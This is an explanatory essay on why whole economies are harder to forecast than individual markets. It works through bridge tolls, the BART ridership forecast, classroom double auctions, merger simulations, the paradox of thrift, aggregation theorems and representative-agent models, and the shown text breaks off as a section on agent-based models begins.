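# Why macroeconomics is harder to predict than microeconomics: expectations, reflexivity and probability forecasts

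## Microeconomic models, macroeconomic models and what counts as a prediction

Microeconomics studies the choices of households and firms and the particular markets in which they trade. Macroeconomics studies the economy as a whole, including total output, inflation, unemployment, and recessions, in which output and employment fall together. Microeconomists can often forecast how people will respond to a price or a tax, while macroeconomists have a poor record of forecasting recessions.

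Two questions about 2027 illustrate the contrast. The first is how a toll rise will affect traffic on the Throgs Neck Bridge, which joins Queens to the Bronx. The financial plan of New York's transit authority includes a rise in bridge tolls in March 2027, probably of about 5.8%. According to *History and Projection of Traffic, Toll Revenues and Expenses* (2026), which the engineering firm Stantec wrote for the agency that runs the bridge, drivers who pay by electronic tag will make about 0.6% fewer crossings than they would have without the rise. The bridge carries some 44 million paying vehicles a year, so that is roughly a quarter of a million crossings.

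In June 2026, the officials who set interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, projected how fast the American economy would grow in 2027. The highest projection was 2.9%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*, and the lowest was 1.9%, according to its companion series.

Answering the toll question means estimating the effect of one change, while answering the growth question means estimating the total after every change has had its effect. Some of the contrast between microeconomics and macroeconomics comes from this difference, and a few definitions help separate that part from the rest.

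### What a model takes as given and what it solves for

An economic model is a set of equations, or of rules in a computer program, that links some quantities to others. A parameter is a number in the model that the economist treats as fixed, usually a measure of how strongly one thing responds to another. The Throgs Neck figure depends on one parameter, the toll elasticity of traffic, which is the percentage change in traffic for each 1% rise in the toll. Stantec uses −0.10 for tag users on that bridge, so a 5.8% rise in the toll gives a 0.58% fall in their traffic. The elasticity seems to have changed little in three decades. *Bridge and tunnel toll elasticities in New York*, a 1992 statistical analysis of twelve years of monthly traffic at the same agency's crossings, put the median elasticity for cars at −0.10. The median of Stantec's nine figures for tag users in 2026 is −0.12.

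Most models have more than one equation. Suppose that shoppers in a small town buy strawberries according to the demand equation Q = 100 − 10P, where P is the price in dollars per kilo and Q is the number of kilos per day. Growers supply Q = 20 + 10P. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, given what everybody else is doing. Here it is the price at which shoppers want to buy exactly as much as growers want to sell:

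100 − 10P = 20 + 10P, so P = 4 and Q = 60.

The economist had to supply the four parameters. The price and the quantity came out of the solution.

Now the town charges growers a tax of $1 per kilo. Growers keep P − 1 per kilo, so supply becomes 20 + 10(P − 1), or 10 + 10P. In the new equilibrium, shoppers pay 50 cents more per kilo, or $4.50, growers keep 50 cents less, and sales fall by 5 kilos to 55.

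A shock is a change that comes from outside the model. Suppose a factory closes in the week the tax begins, and shoppers now want 10 fewer kilos at any price. Demand is now 90 − 10P, and with the tax the market settles at $4 and 50 kilos, so a forecast of 55 kilos would be wrong. A reporter who compared prices before and after would find $4 both times and might conclude that the tax had no effect on them. But with the same shock and no tax, the price would have been $3.50 and sales 55 kilos. The tax still raised the price by 50 cents and cut sales by 5 kilos, as the model implied.

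A model is stochastic if it includes chance, so that the same known conditions can lead to different outcomes. To make the strawberry market stochastic, we can replace the 100 in the demand equation with 100 + e, where e is a random number that changes daily. Sales before the tax are then 60 + e/2. If e is typically about 10 in either direction, sales typically vary by 5 kilos, which is as much as the effect of the tax. We could therefore tell almost nothing from a single day's sales about whether the economist had predicted the tax's effect correctly.

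In economics, an expectation is a belief about the future that affects what someone does now. For example, growers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect at harvest, not the price on the day they plant. Expectations matter in many single markets, and they matter throughout macroeconomics because saving, hiring, investment and wage bargains all depend on them.

The strawberry example is a partial-equilibrium model, which covers one market and holds everything else fixed. A general-equilibrium model lets all markets adjust to one another. Shoppers would switch to raspberries, pickers would look for other work, and the town would spend its $55 a day of tax revenue on something. Holding everything else fixed can mislead even in a study of one city's roads. In January 2025 New York began to charge drivers for entering the busiest part of Manhattan. *The Network-Wide Effects of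 Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) found that the charge raised speeds inside the zone by 11%, and that traffic outside it sped up as well. Uncharged trips vastly outnumber charged ones, so their small individual gains made up most of the total benefit to drivers, which a study confined to the charged streets would have missed.

### Three tasks that share the word "predict"

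When people ask whether economics can predict, they may have any of three tasks in mind: explaining the past, conditional forecasting and unconditional forecasting.

Much of macroeconomics explains the past. A member of the public asked whether macroeconomics could predict anything accurately, and suggested renaming it history. Iowa State University's *Is Macro Economics Predictive?*, written in reply, largely conceded the point, saying that most of the subject is about understanding what has already happened. Explanation is easier than forecasting because the economist already knows which shocks occurred. For example, the strawberry model fully accounts for the 50 kilos once we know that the factory has closed.

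The same reply attributes the difficulty to differences between people. All blocks of ice float, but people differ, so it is hard to foresee who would do what if a sales tax went up. This explains well why individuals are hard to predict, but less well why totals are. Stantec cannot identify which drivers will stop using the Throgs Neck Bridge, but it doesn't need to in order to forecast how many will.

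A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a particular event or action occurs, such as a tax rise, while an unconditional forecast has no such condition. The essay *why forecast* illustrates the difference with mortality. An unconditional forecast would give the date of your death, and a conditional one is that smoking will bring it forward by some years. A doctor can be confident about the effect of smoking without having any idea of the date.

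The economist Simon Wren-Lewis set out why the unconditional task is harder on his blog, Mainly Macro (2014). National output depends on demand abroad, government spending, oil prices, interest rates and a great deal else. In the simplest form,

Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ + e,

where Y is output, the Xs are the influences on it, the bs are parameters and e is chance. To forecast the effect of a change in interest rates alone, call them X₁, an economist needs a good estimate of b₁. To forecast Y itself, the economist needs every b, a forecast of every X, and some luck with e. Wren-Lewis concluded that bad unconditional forecasts are very weak evidence about how good a model is at conditional ones. As successes of the conditional kind he cited three that Paul Krugman had claimed for Keynesian economists in the years after the 2008 crisis: extra government debt did not push up interest rates,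 the central banks' bond purchases did not cause hyperinflation, and austerity did reduce output.

Conversely, a model that forecasts well may be a poor guide to policy. John Cochrane, a free-market economist who shares few of Wren-Lewis's views on policy, used the yield curve as an example in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). The slope of the curve, which is the gap between interest rates on long and short loans, is a good warning sign of recession. But forcing the slope to change would not necessarily prevent a recession, just as changing a weather forecast would not change the weather. An unconditional forecast needs only a reliable correlation, while forecasting the effect of a policy requires knowing what causes what.

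### Comparing like with like

Both branches face both kinds of question.

| | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics | How much traffic will a 5.8% toll rise cost the bridge? | How many vehicles will use the city's toll crossings next year? |
| Macroeconomics | How much will output fall if the central bank raises interest rates by one point? | How fast will the economy grow next year, and when will the next recession start? |

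The usual comparison between microeconomists' conditional forecasts and macroeconomists' unconditional ones is unfair and misdescribes what economists do. According to Cochrane, the great majority of economists spend most of their time on conditional questions. He compares asking the average economist about next quarter's unemployment to asking a tornado physicist whether it will rain at the weekend.

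Stantec also has to make unconditional forecasts of traffic, and their results look much more like those of macroeconomics. In April 2025 the firm forecast that 334.1 million paying vehicles would use the agency's nine crossings that year. The actual number was 338.1 million, a miss of 1.2%. The forecast implied a fall of about 1% from 2024, but traffic rose by 0.2%. The same error in a forecast of national output would have meant predicting a recession that did not happen. One reason for the miss is that the agency postponed a toll rise from 2025 to January 2026. However, at Stantec's elasticities, even an 8% rise in force all year would have reduced traffic by only about 1%, so the delay probably does not explain the whole miss.

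The forecast for 2026 had to allow for fuel prices, an uncertain economy and the weather. In January and February, with two major snowstorms and a toll rise, traffic on the Throgs Neck Bridge was 5.3% lower than a year earlier. That drop is about nine times the effect Stantec expects from the 2027 toll rise.

Forecasters of whole economies face the same problem but have to guess many more influences. In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, raised its forecast of world growth for 2026 from 2.9%, the figure it had given in September, to 3.2% (Euronews, *Global economy to grow 3.2% in 2026 despite energy shock, OECD says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) attributes the change partly to better than expected third-quarter results in several countries. The OECD also forecast that the United States would grow by 2.4% in 2027.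 To do so, it had to forecast the Federal Reserve's decisions as well. It expected the Fed to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point that month and again early in 2027, as 冯 reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai (*经合组织：美联储本月加息25个基点*, 2026). An economist with a conditional question could have taken interest rates as given.

In practice, conditional and unconditional forecasts overlap. The OECD assumed a path for energy prices, and each Federal Reserve official assumes the interest-rate policy they think appropriate. A question about the date of the next recession is closer to asking for a purely unconditional forecast. In a survey of macroeconomists at the end of 2026, the most common answer to that question was 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

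Comparing the two fields on conditional forecasts alone narrows the contrast between them, but probably does not remove it. Macroeconomists' conditional forecasts are hard to check because they must be compared with something that did not happen. Wren-Lewis had compared macroeconomics to medicine, which also gives sound advice without foreseeing each person's health. A reader replied that doctors treat many patients, while macroeconomics has one, or at best a few who differ greatly from each other. Stantec can draw on nine crossings and twenty-two toll rises since 1972, but macroeconomists have no second United States in which the central bank left interest rates alone. Cochrane also makes only a modest claim for conditional forecasting, that economists know the direction and general effects of many policies but "assigning numbers is a lot harder".

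### The main kinds of macroeconomic model

Macroeconomists use four main kinds of model. The oldest, which Jan Tinbergen pioneered for the Netherlands, is a large system of equations for consumption, investment, prices and other variables. It can have hundreds or thousands of equations, and economists estimate their parameters from past national statistics.

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models assume that households and firms choose the best plan they can, given their budgets and expectations. Random shocks, for instance to productivity, then make the economy fluctuate. In a simple version, spending depends on interest rates and expected future activity, inflation depends on the level of economic activity, and the central bank sets interest rates in response.

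Purely statistical models use little economic theory. In a vector autoregression, a common type, each variable is a weighted sum of its own recent values and those of the other variables, plus a random error. Agent-based simulations include more detail about individuals. A computer tracks many households, firms and banks, each following fairly simple rules, and the economist adds up the results. The simulated markets need not reach equilibrium.

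These models suit different tasks. Blanchard (2018), which defends DSGE models but admits their flaws, proposes separate classes of model for theory, policy and forecasting, among others. In a blog post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Olivier Blanchard assigned forecasting, where accuracy is what counts, to the statistical models. Cochrane argues that the big theory-based models forecast no better than simple correlations because so many unforeseeable shocks occur on top of the linkages that economists understand. Central banks still keep such models. Wren-Lewis argues in another post on Mainly Macro that they do so because policymakers need to know the effects of their own decisions, and the models are much better at predicting those than at unconditional forecasting.

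Economists have proposed four main causes for the difficulty of macroeconomic prediction:

- The behaviour of a whole economy may not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of its members.
- A country has only one economy and few recessions, so economists have little data from which to estimate anything.
- People act on what they expect, and when their expectations shift, relationships that held in the past may stop holding.
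- People read forecasts and respond to them, which can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely.

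## What microeconomic models predict well, and where they fail

If these four causes explain why macroeconomics is hard to predict, economists should predict better where the causes are weak. They are weak in many microeconomic cases, and some microeconomic forecasts have been very accurate. Others have been poor, and these failures help show which conditions a good forecast needs.

### Ridership on a railway that had not opened

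In the early 1970s the San Francisco area was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Planners then relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that trips between two zones rise with the zones' size and fall with the travel time between them. Planners could learn little from such a model about a kind of transport that did not exist yet. In 1971 McFadden proposed modelling each traveller's choice and adding up the results instead, as he describes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), an excerpt from his Nobel address.

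In McFadden's model, each way of getting to work has a score for each commuter. The score falls with the minutes and dollars the trip takes, at rates that the economist estimates from the choices people already make. Commuters also differ in ways that no survey records, so the model adds a random term to each score, and the commuter picks the option with the highest total. With a convenient assumption about the random terms, the probability of choosing option i is

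P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)],

where Vᵢ is the score of option i before the random term. Economists call this the multinomial logit model.

Suppose that each minute lowers the score by 0.05 and each dollar by 0.25. Driving takes 30 minutes and costs $4, so it scores −2.5. The bus takes 50 minutes and costs $2, so it scores −3. The formula gives a 62% chance of driving and a 38% chance of taking the bus. A planner then proposes a train that takes 40 minutes and costs $3. Nobody has ridden it, but the economist can score it using the same weights for time and money, which gives −2.75. The new probabilities are 42% for driving, 25% for the bus and 33% for the train. Averaging the train's probability over a representative sample of commuters gives a forecast of its share.

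McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

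The official forecast put BART's share of work trips at about 15%. Melvin Webber, who introduced McFadden's article in ACCESS Magazine, recalled that BART had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

The near-perfect forecast for BART was partly luck, since the forecasts for the other three shares were off by 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points. McFadden admitted that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. The formula may have contributed to the second error. In the example above, the train takes a third of the drivers and a third of the bus riders, because the formula keeps the ratio between any two options' shares the same whatever else is available. If a real train draws mostly on bus riders, the model will predict too many people on buses and too few in cars. The table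 shows errors in that direction for buses and for people driving alone.

Even so, McFadden's forecast was far better than the official one, and his method became standard in transport planning and marketing. But as far as Webber knew, few later forecasts of rail ridership in other American cities came close to the actual figures, even though McFadden's models were publicly available. Webber called those forecasts overly optimistic, and McFadden attributed part of BART's own error to boosterism.

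### Prices in a classroom market

McFadden predicted what people would choose at given prices. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith tested whether supply and demand could predict the price. He divided students into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer got a card with the most they could pay, and each seller got a card with the least they could accept. Anyone could call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction because both sides name prices. After five or ten minutes the round ended, and the students began again with the same cards.

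In the first test, eleven buyers held cards from $3.25 down to 75 cents, and the eleven sellers' cards covered the same range. Supply and demand crossed at a price of $2.00 and six sales. No student could have worked this out, because each saw only one card. The rules also allowed other results, since all eleven pairs could have traded at prices ranging from 75 cents to $3.25. The average price was $1.80 in the first round, $1.86 in the second, and $2.02 or $2.03 in the remaining three. Smith found a strong tendency towards the predicted price in eight of ten tests.

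In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same minimum of $3.10, so the predicted price of $3.10 left sellers with no profit. They held out for more, and the price settled about 20 cents above the prediction. When Smith later repeated the design with real money, including five cents for each completed trade, the price reached $3.10. In the other exception, only sellers could name prices. Some buyers overpaid in the first round and then refused high offers, so the average price ended at $2.12, below the predicted $2.25.

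*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports more recent experiments in markets where nearly all the gains at the predicted price go to one side. Prices still converged to the prediction when traders knew everyone's values and costs, but consistently missed it when traders had market power, meaning they could move the price by withholding trades.

Smith also pointed out that supply and demand rarely stay constant in real markets for as long as they did in the classroom. By the later rounds, one group of graduate students was trading within about 1% of the predicted price. Smith then handed out new buyers' cards that raised demand. In the next round the average price was $3.68, above the new prediction of $3.45, and it then fell to $3.52. The students could not resell what they bought, so they had no reason to guess what someone else might pay for it later.

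### Forecasting the results of experiments

Researchers can also test what economists know by asking them to predict an experiment's results. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) did this for an experiment in which people pressed two keys in turn under 15 treatments, including different rates of pay and various psychological incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, since individual errors partly cancel. More cited and more senior academics were no more accurate than others. Experts as a group were better than non-experts at predicting amounts of effort, but not at ranking the treatments.

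Such forecasts are useful only if people in the next experiment respond much as people did in earlier ones. In a follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *Why Experts Are Often Bad at Predicting Test Results*, DellaVigna and Pope varied who took part and replaced the key-pressing with a coding exercise, and the results were similar.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed a much larger collection of forecasts, covering a wider range of research. It included 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the forecasts, therefore recommends averaging several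 forecasts and shrinking the result towards a realistic benchmark.

Language models can now make these forecasts too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models the plans that economists had registered before their experiments, and compared the models' forecasts with results published after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely an outcome varies between people.

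Most of the effects were small, so comparing Astra's error with that of simple guesses is more informative than looking at its size alone. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing no effect. Astra therefore cut the squared error of the no-effect guess by about half. Some of the remaining error was noise in the experiments. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract that noise, the reduction was about three-fifths.

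This is an advance on the models of two years earlier. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the results of survey experiments but only weakly with those of field experiments, which take place in ordinary life. Vivalt's sample may still make the models look more accurate than they are, because it includes only studies with detailed plans, and most of the 14,103 questions drawn from those plans had no matching result that Vivalt could use.

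Past results from elsewhere can be surprisingly poor predictors of a programme's effect. Vivalt took an older set of studies, mostly grouped by programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash grants on school enrolment, and predicted each study from the others in its group. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations. This shows that a programme's effect can vary a good deal from place to place, but not how much better the language models are, because the samples differ.

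Social scientists do worse at forecasting how a whole society will change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two forecasting tournaments. In the first, 86 teams forecast trends such as political polarization and life satisfaction over a year. Across both tournaments, teams were on average no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the past average would continue. Unlike forecasts of experiments, these forecasts were unconditional.

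### Mergers and minimum wages

Competition authorities often need to know how much prices will rise if two rivals merge. Suppose a cereal maker sells one box a week to each of 1,000 customers and earns $1 a box. Raising the price by 10 cents would lose 100 customers. The firm would gain $90 on the 900 boxes it still sold and lose $100 on the 100 it didn't, so it leaves the price alone. But if 30 of the lost customers would switch to a rival's cereal that also earns $1 a box, a company that owned both brands would get $30 back, and the price rise would add $20 to its profit.

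A merger simulation does this calculation for a whole market. The economist estimates how customers switch between products, works out what costs would make current prices the most profitable, and solves for new prices under joint ownership. Economists check the forecast with merger retrospectives, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines as studies that use data from before and after a merger to examine how prices, output or quality changed.

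Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026) compared simulated price changes with actual ones for 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods. The simulated changes were typically larger. Yet full simulations were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than either simpler approximations or regulators' rules of thumb based on market shares. If the simulations leave out cost reductions after a merger or new products from rivals, that could explain some of the overprediction.

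The sample contains only mergers that went ahead, and forecasts can influence which ones do. If authorities block the mergers that look worst, economists never see whether the forecasts for those mergers were right. *Merger simulations in EU merger control* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2025) describes 25 years of cases in which both the European Commission and the merging companies submitted simulations, often using different methods. The use of simulations in EU cases has declined since the late 2010s.

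Economists have disagreed even about whether minimum wages raise or lower employment. In the basic supply-and-demand model, a minimum above the market wage makes employers hire fewer people. But some employers have few competitors for staff and must raise pay to attract more. For example, an employer with ten workers at $10 an hour might have to pay $11 to attract an eleventh. If everyone must get the same wage, the eleventh worker adds $21 an hour to the wage bill: $11 for the newcomer and $1 more for each of the other ten. If the employer expects that worker to bring in $15 an hour, it will not hire. With a minimum wage of $11, the other ten already earn $11, so the eleventh adds only $11 an hour and the employer hires.

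Both models are coherent, so the answer has to come from evidence. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states and found no fall in New Jersey's employment relative to Pennsylvania's. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records and found a fall. Economists still argue about which data to trust and which places make a fair comparison.

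Bill Woolsey, quoted in The Money Illusion's *Bill Woolsey on micro vs. macro* (2013), cited this dispute to criticize microeconomists who look down on macroeconomics. He argued that once a microeconomic question becomes politically controversial, people dispute both the basic model and the evidence. Politics probably prolongs the argument. But even without politics, this question would be harder than predicting the effect of a bridge toll, because every plausible model predicts that a higher toll will reduce traffic.

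### What the successes have in common

In the successful cases, economists could reasonably treat most other things as fixed. BART was too small to change the region's wages or the price of petrol much, and Smith designed his experiments to keep supply and demand constant. Merger simulations are less reliable because costs and products can change in the years after a merger.

The successes also involved many comparable people or repeated trials. McFadden could use data on many commuters to estimate how much they valued a minute, and Smith could run the same market five times in an hour. Experiments help because they show what happens without the treatment, which the two sides in the minimum-wage dispute cannot observe. But they are not essential, since neither BART nor the toll rises that Stantec used to estimate how drivers respond were experiments in this sense.

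Finally, the people whose behaviour economists were forecasting rarely saw the forecast or had any reason to act on it. A commuter choosing between the train and the car did not care whether McFadden had predicted 6% or 15%. Mergers are an exception, because the forecast price rise matters a great deal to the companies that want to merge and to the authorities that may stop them.

### One company's shares and a country's bread

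None of these conditions is strictly a matter of size. A country's yearly bread consumption is easier to predict than a single company's share price.

Merger simulations give at least some guide to what will happen to the prices of the merged companies' products, but the reaction of the buyer's share price is harder to predict. *Are acquirer stock price reactions to M&A announcements in any way predictable?* (2025) used machine learning to forecast that reaction. Some of the more flexible methods had a little success, but overall predictability was low. Scott Sumner, who writes The Money Illusion, argued in reply to a reader that economists should expect this. Standard theory implies that nobody can reliably forecast asset prices, because traders act on any good forecast at once. Successful prediction would therefore be evidence against the theory.

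National bread consumption depends mostly on the number of people and on habits that change slowly. If a country ate 2 million tonnes last year, its population grows by 0.5% a year and each person eats 1.5% less, a forecaster would expect about 1.98 million tonnes this year. Individual households may switch between bread and rice, but these changes largely cancel out, and hardly anyone eats more bread because they expect their neighbours to.

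The comparison is fair only if it is between forecasts of changes. Share prices and national output are both easy to forecast as levels, because tomorrow's share price will usually be close to today's and next year's output will usually be within a few percent of this year's. But investors want to know whether the share price will rise or fall, and governments want to know whether output will grow by 2% or shrink by 1%. The trend probably accounts for much of the change for bread, but it is almost no help in predicting changes in the share price.

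National output, like bread consumption, is the sum of millions of decisions. But it includes new factories, houses and machines, which people order partly based on what they expect others to buy.

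## Why adding up individuals does not give a model of the economy

A whole economy would be easier to forecast than any of its parts if individual changes always cancelled out, as they largely do for bread.

### When individual differences cancel out

In a population of a million people, each person's monthly spending might vary with a standard deviation, or typical variation, of $10. If these variations are independent, the standard deviation of average spending is $10 divided by the square root of a million, or one cent.

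Now add a correlation of 0.01 between every two people. A correlation of 1 would mean that their spending moved in lockstep, so nobody would notice 0.01 by watching two neighbours. But for n people with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

With these numbers, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is almost exactly 1. The average now varies by about $1, a hundred times as much as before. A larger population would not reduce this variation, because the second term does not shrink as n grows. The average of a million slightly correlated people varies as much as the average of 100 independent people.

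Correlations like this arise when something affects everyone at once, such as a banking panic or a jump in the price of oil. These common shocks do not cancel out in the average. They also occur in single markets. The snowstorms of early 2026, for example, kept many drivers off the Throgs Neck Bridge on the same days. But microeconomists can often remove a common shock by comparing two groups that both went through it. If half of the million people face a new tax and the other half do not, the common shock moves both averages equally, so the difference between them varies by only about two cents. When a government taxes the whole country, macroeconomists have no untaxed group to use for comparison.

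### The paradox of thrift

Even if economists could ask all households how they plan to respond to a shock, adding up the answers might not show how the economy would respond. One person's spending is another person's income, so plans that would work separately may not work together.

Consider an economy without a government or foreign trade. Households spend 10 plus 80% of their income, firms invest 20, and total income Y equals total spending:

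Y = 10 + 0.8Y + 20, so Y = 150.

Households consume 130 and save 20.

Then all households decide to spend 5 less at every level of income. A single household that did this would save more, because its spending has almost no effect on its own income. When all of them do it, firms lose 5 in sales, so their workers and owners lose 5 in income and cut their spending by a further 4. That lowers incomes by another 4 and spending by another 3.2, and so on. Income falls by a total of 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25, to 125. Households now consume 105 and save 20, the same as before, rather than the 25 a forecaster would have expected from adding up their plans.

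This result, the paradox of thrift, depends on investment staying at 20. In this economy, firms invest whatever households do not consume, so saving always equals investment. If the central bank cut interest rates enough to raise investment to 25, income would stay at 150 and households would save 25, as they intended. If firms invested less because their sales had dropped, total saving would fall. To forecast the effect of thrift, an economist therefore has to know how firms and the central bank will react, which a survey of households does not show.

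### What rational individuals imply about markets

The thrift example assumed a rule for how households spend. Many economists wanted a firmer foundation, in which they would start with individuals who choose rationally and derive how the markets for all goods behave together. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that rationality alone implies very little about how those markets behave.

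Their theorem concerns an exchange economy, in which people start with some goods and trade them. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want at given prices minus the amount they already have. The economy is in equilibrium when total excess demand is zero for every good. If everyone is rational in the textbook sense, total excess demand has three properties:

- Continuity: a small change in prices causes only a small change in excess demand.
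- Walras's law: the total value of excess demand across all goods is zero, because people can spend only what their own goods are worth.
- Homogeneity of degree zero: doubling every price changes nothing, because only relative prices matter.

*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) sets out Debreu's version of the theorem, in which prices are scaled to add up to 1. For any function with these three properties and any minimum price ε above zero, there is an economy with a finite number of consumers whose total excess demand equals that function whenever all prices are above ε. Each of these textbook consumers always prefers more to less, prefers mixtures to extremes, and starts with some of every good.

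An example with two goods shows how much this allows. Let p be the price of an apple in pears, and let the excess demand for apples be

z(p) = −(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3).

By the theorem, some group of rational consumers has this excess demand over as wide a range of prices as we like. Excess demand is zero at prices of 1, 2 and 3, so there are three equilibria. If the price rises when people want more apples than there are and falls when they want fewer, a price just below 2 will fall to 1, and a price just above 2 will rise to 3.

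The effect of a change in tastes is just as hard to guess. Suppose the price of apples starts at the equilibrium of 1. If excess demand for apples rises by 0.3 at every price, the price rises to about 1.2. But if excess demand rises by 0.4 instead, there is no longer an equilibrium near 1, and the price rises to about 3.2.

The theorem shows only that individual rationality does not prevent markets from behaving like this, not that real markets do. Debreu's proof relies on odd consumers, each of whom always wants more of one particular good, whatever the other goods cost. Wong (1997) states in *Excess demand functions, equilibrium prices, and existence of equilibrium* that the results of the 1970s fully characterise excess demand only on special sets of positive prices. Yves Balasko argued that far fewer excess demand functions are possible once we consider what happens as prices approach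 zero, but Kirman did not think this affected the main point.

Forecasting is still possible under the theorem, because an economist can measure how total demand responds to prices without deriving it from individual choices, as Stantec does with tolls. The theorem concerns relative prices in an economy without production, so it cannot by itself explain why recessions are hard to foresee. It means that economists need a further assumption before they can treat the whole economy as if it behaved like one of its members.

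### The representative agent

Many macroeconomic models make that assumption directly. They replace all households with one representative agent, which receives the nation's income and chooses the nation's consumption. The excess demand of a single textbook consumer gives a unique and stable equilibrium, so the problem of the apples does not arise.

Treating the economy as a single representative person is legitimate only under restrictive conditions. One is that everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that how people divide their spending between goods depends on prices but not on how rich they are. Total demand then doesn't depend on who has the money. If people have different homothetic preferences, each person's share of total income must stay fixed whatever happens to prices. Kirman thought that few economists would find either case plausible. Jackson and Yariv find in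 *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative can have preferences of the same form as those of the people represented only if each person's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a tenth meal is worth as much as the first.

Kirman's most important objection for forecasting is that a representative agent that fits the economy before a policy change may not fit it afterwards. Suppose Anna and Ben each earn $100, and Anna spends 90% of her income while Ben spends 40% of his. Together they spend $130, so a representative household that earns $200 and spends 65% of it matches their total. A new tax then moves $20 from Ben to Anna. She now spends $108 and he spends $32, a total of $140. The representative household still has $200, so the model predicts no change in spending. Many real policies aim to shift income in this way.

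Kirman also objected to using the representative agent to judge policies. Michael Jerison constructed an example in which the representative agent's choices match the combined choices of the population, yet the agent prefers one situation to another when every actual person prefers the reverse.

When a model with a representative agent fails a test, the reason can also be unclear. National consumption responds less to changes in income than it would if a single far-sighted consumer chose it, and economists have written many technical papers about this puzzle. Kirman cites a model by Richard Clarida in which everyone behaves as the theory predicts and people differ only in age. Total consumption in that model is as smooth as in the data, so the theory of individual behaviour may be right and the assumption of a single consumer wrong. Kirman concluded that economists should abandon the representative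 agent.

### Putting the differences back

Assuming that people are nearly alike does not justify using a representative agent. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that total excess demand can still take any shape the theorem allows when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

However, greater differences between people can make total demand more regular. A commuter may switch abruptly from the bus to the car when the fare passes some threshold. If everyone has the same threshold, ridership collapses at that fare, but if thresholds vary widely, it declines smoothly as the fare rises. Werner Hildenbrand proved in 1983 that if each higher income band contains a smaller share of people than the one below it, demand for every good falls as its price rises, and equilibrium is unique and stable. Kirman did not accept that incomes are distributed this way, but noted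 that Hildenbrand later argued for the same conclusion in a way that avoids this problem. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, widely varied preferences have a similar effect, even if people follow no rule except staying within their budgets. Some of the regularity in markets may therefore come from differences between people rather than from their rationality.

These results are a good answer to the apple example, but not to the paradox of thrift. In that case, each household's spending falls smoothly with its income, and the problem arises because one household's spending affects another's income. To account for this, many economists now build general-equilibrium models with many different households.

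Such models fit some evidence that the simplest models cannot explain. The American government randomised the timing of its stimulus cheques. *Identification in Macroeconomics* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2017) cites research showing that households spent about a quarter of the money on non-durable goods within three months. A textbook household with full access to financial markets would spread the money over its remaining lifetime and spend almost none of it in those three months. Models match the observed spending better if some households cannot borrow or have their savings tied up.

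Models with varied households are difficult to solve because each household needs to predict wages and interest rates to decide how much to save, and these depend on the wealth of every other household. Most of the models build on a shortcut by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, in which households track only average wealth. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) note in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* that economists have rarely used such models to forecast national output.

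### A simulated Austria

Agent-based models allow for more variety because their agents do not have to solve for the best possible plan. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the idea of fitting such a model to a real economy back to a 1974 model by Barbara Bergmann, which could reproduce American statistics for 1967 to 1970. But for decades most agent-based models only imitated general features of economies, such as booms and crashes.

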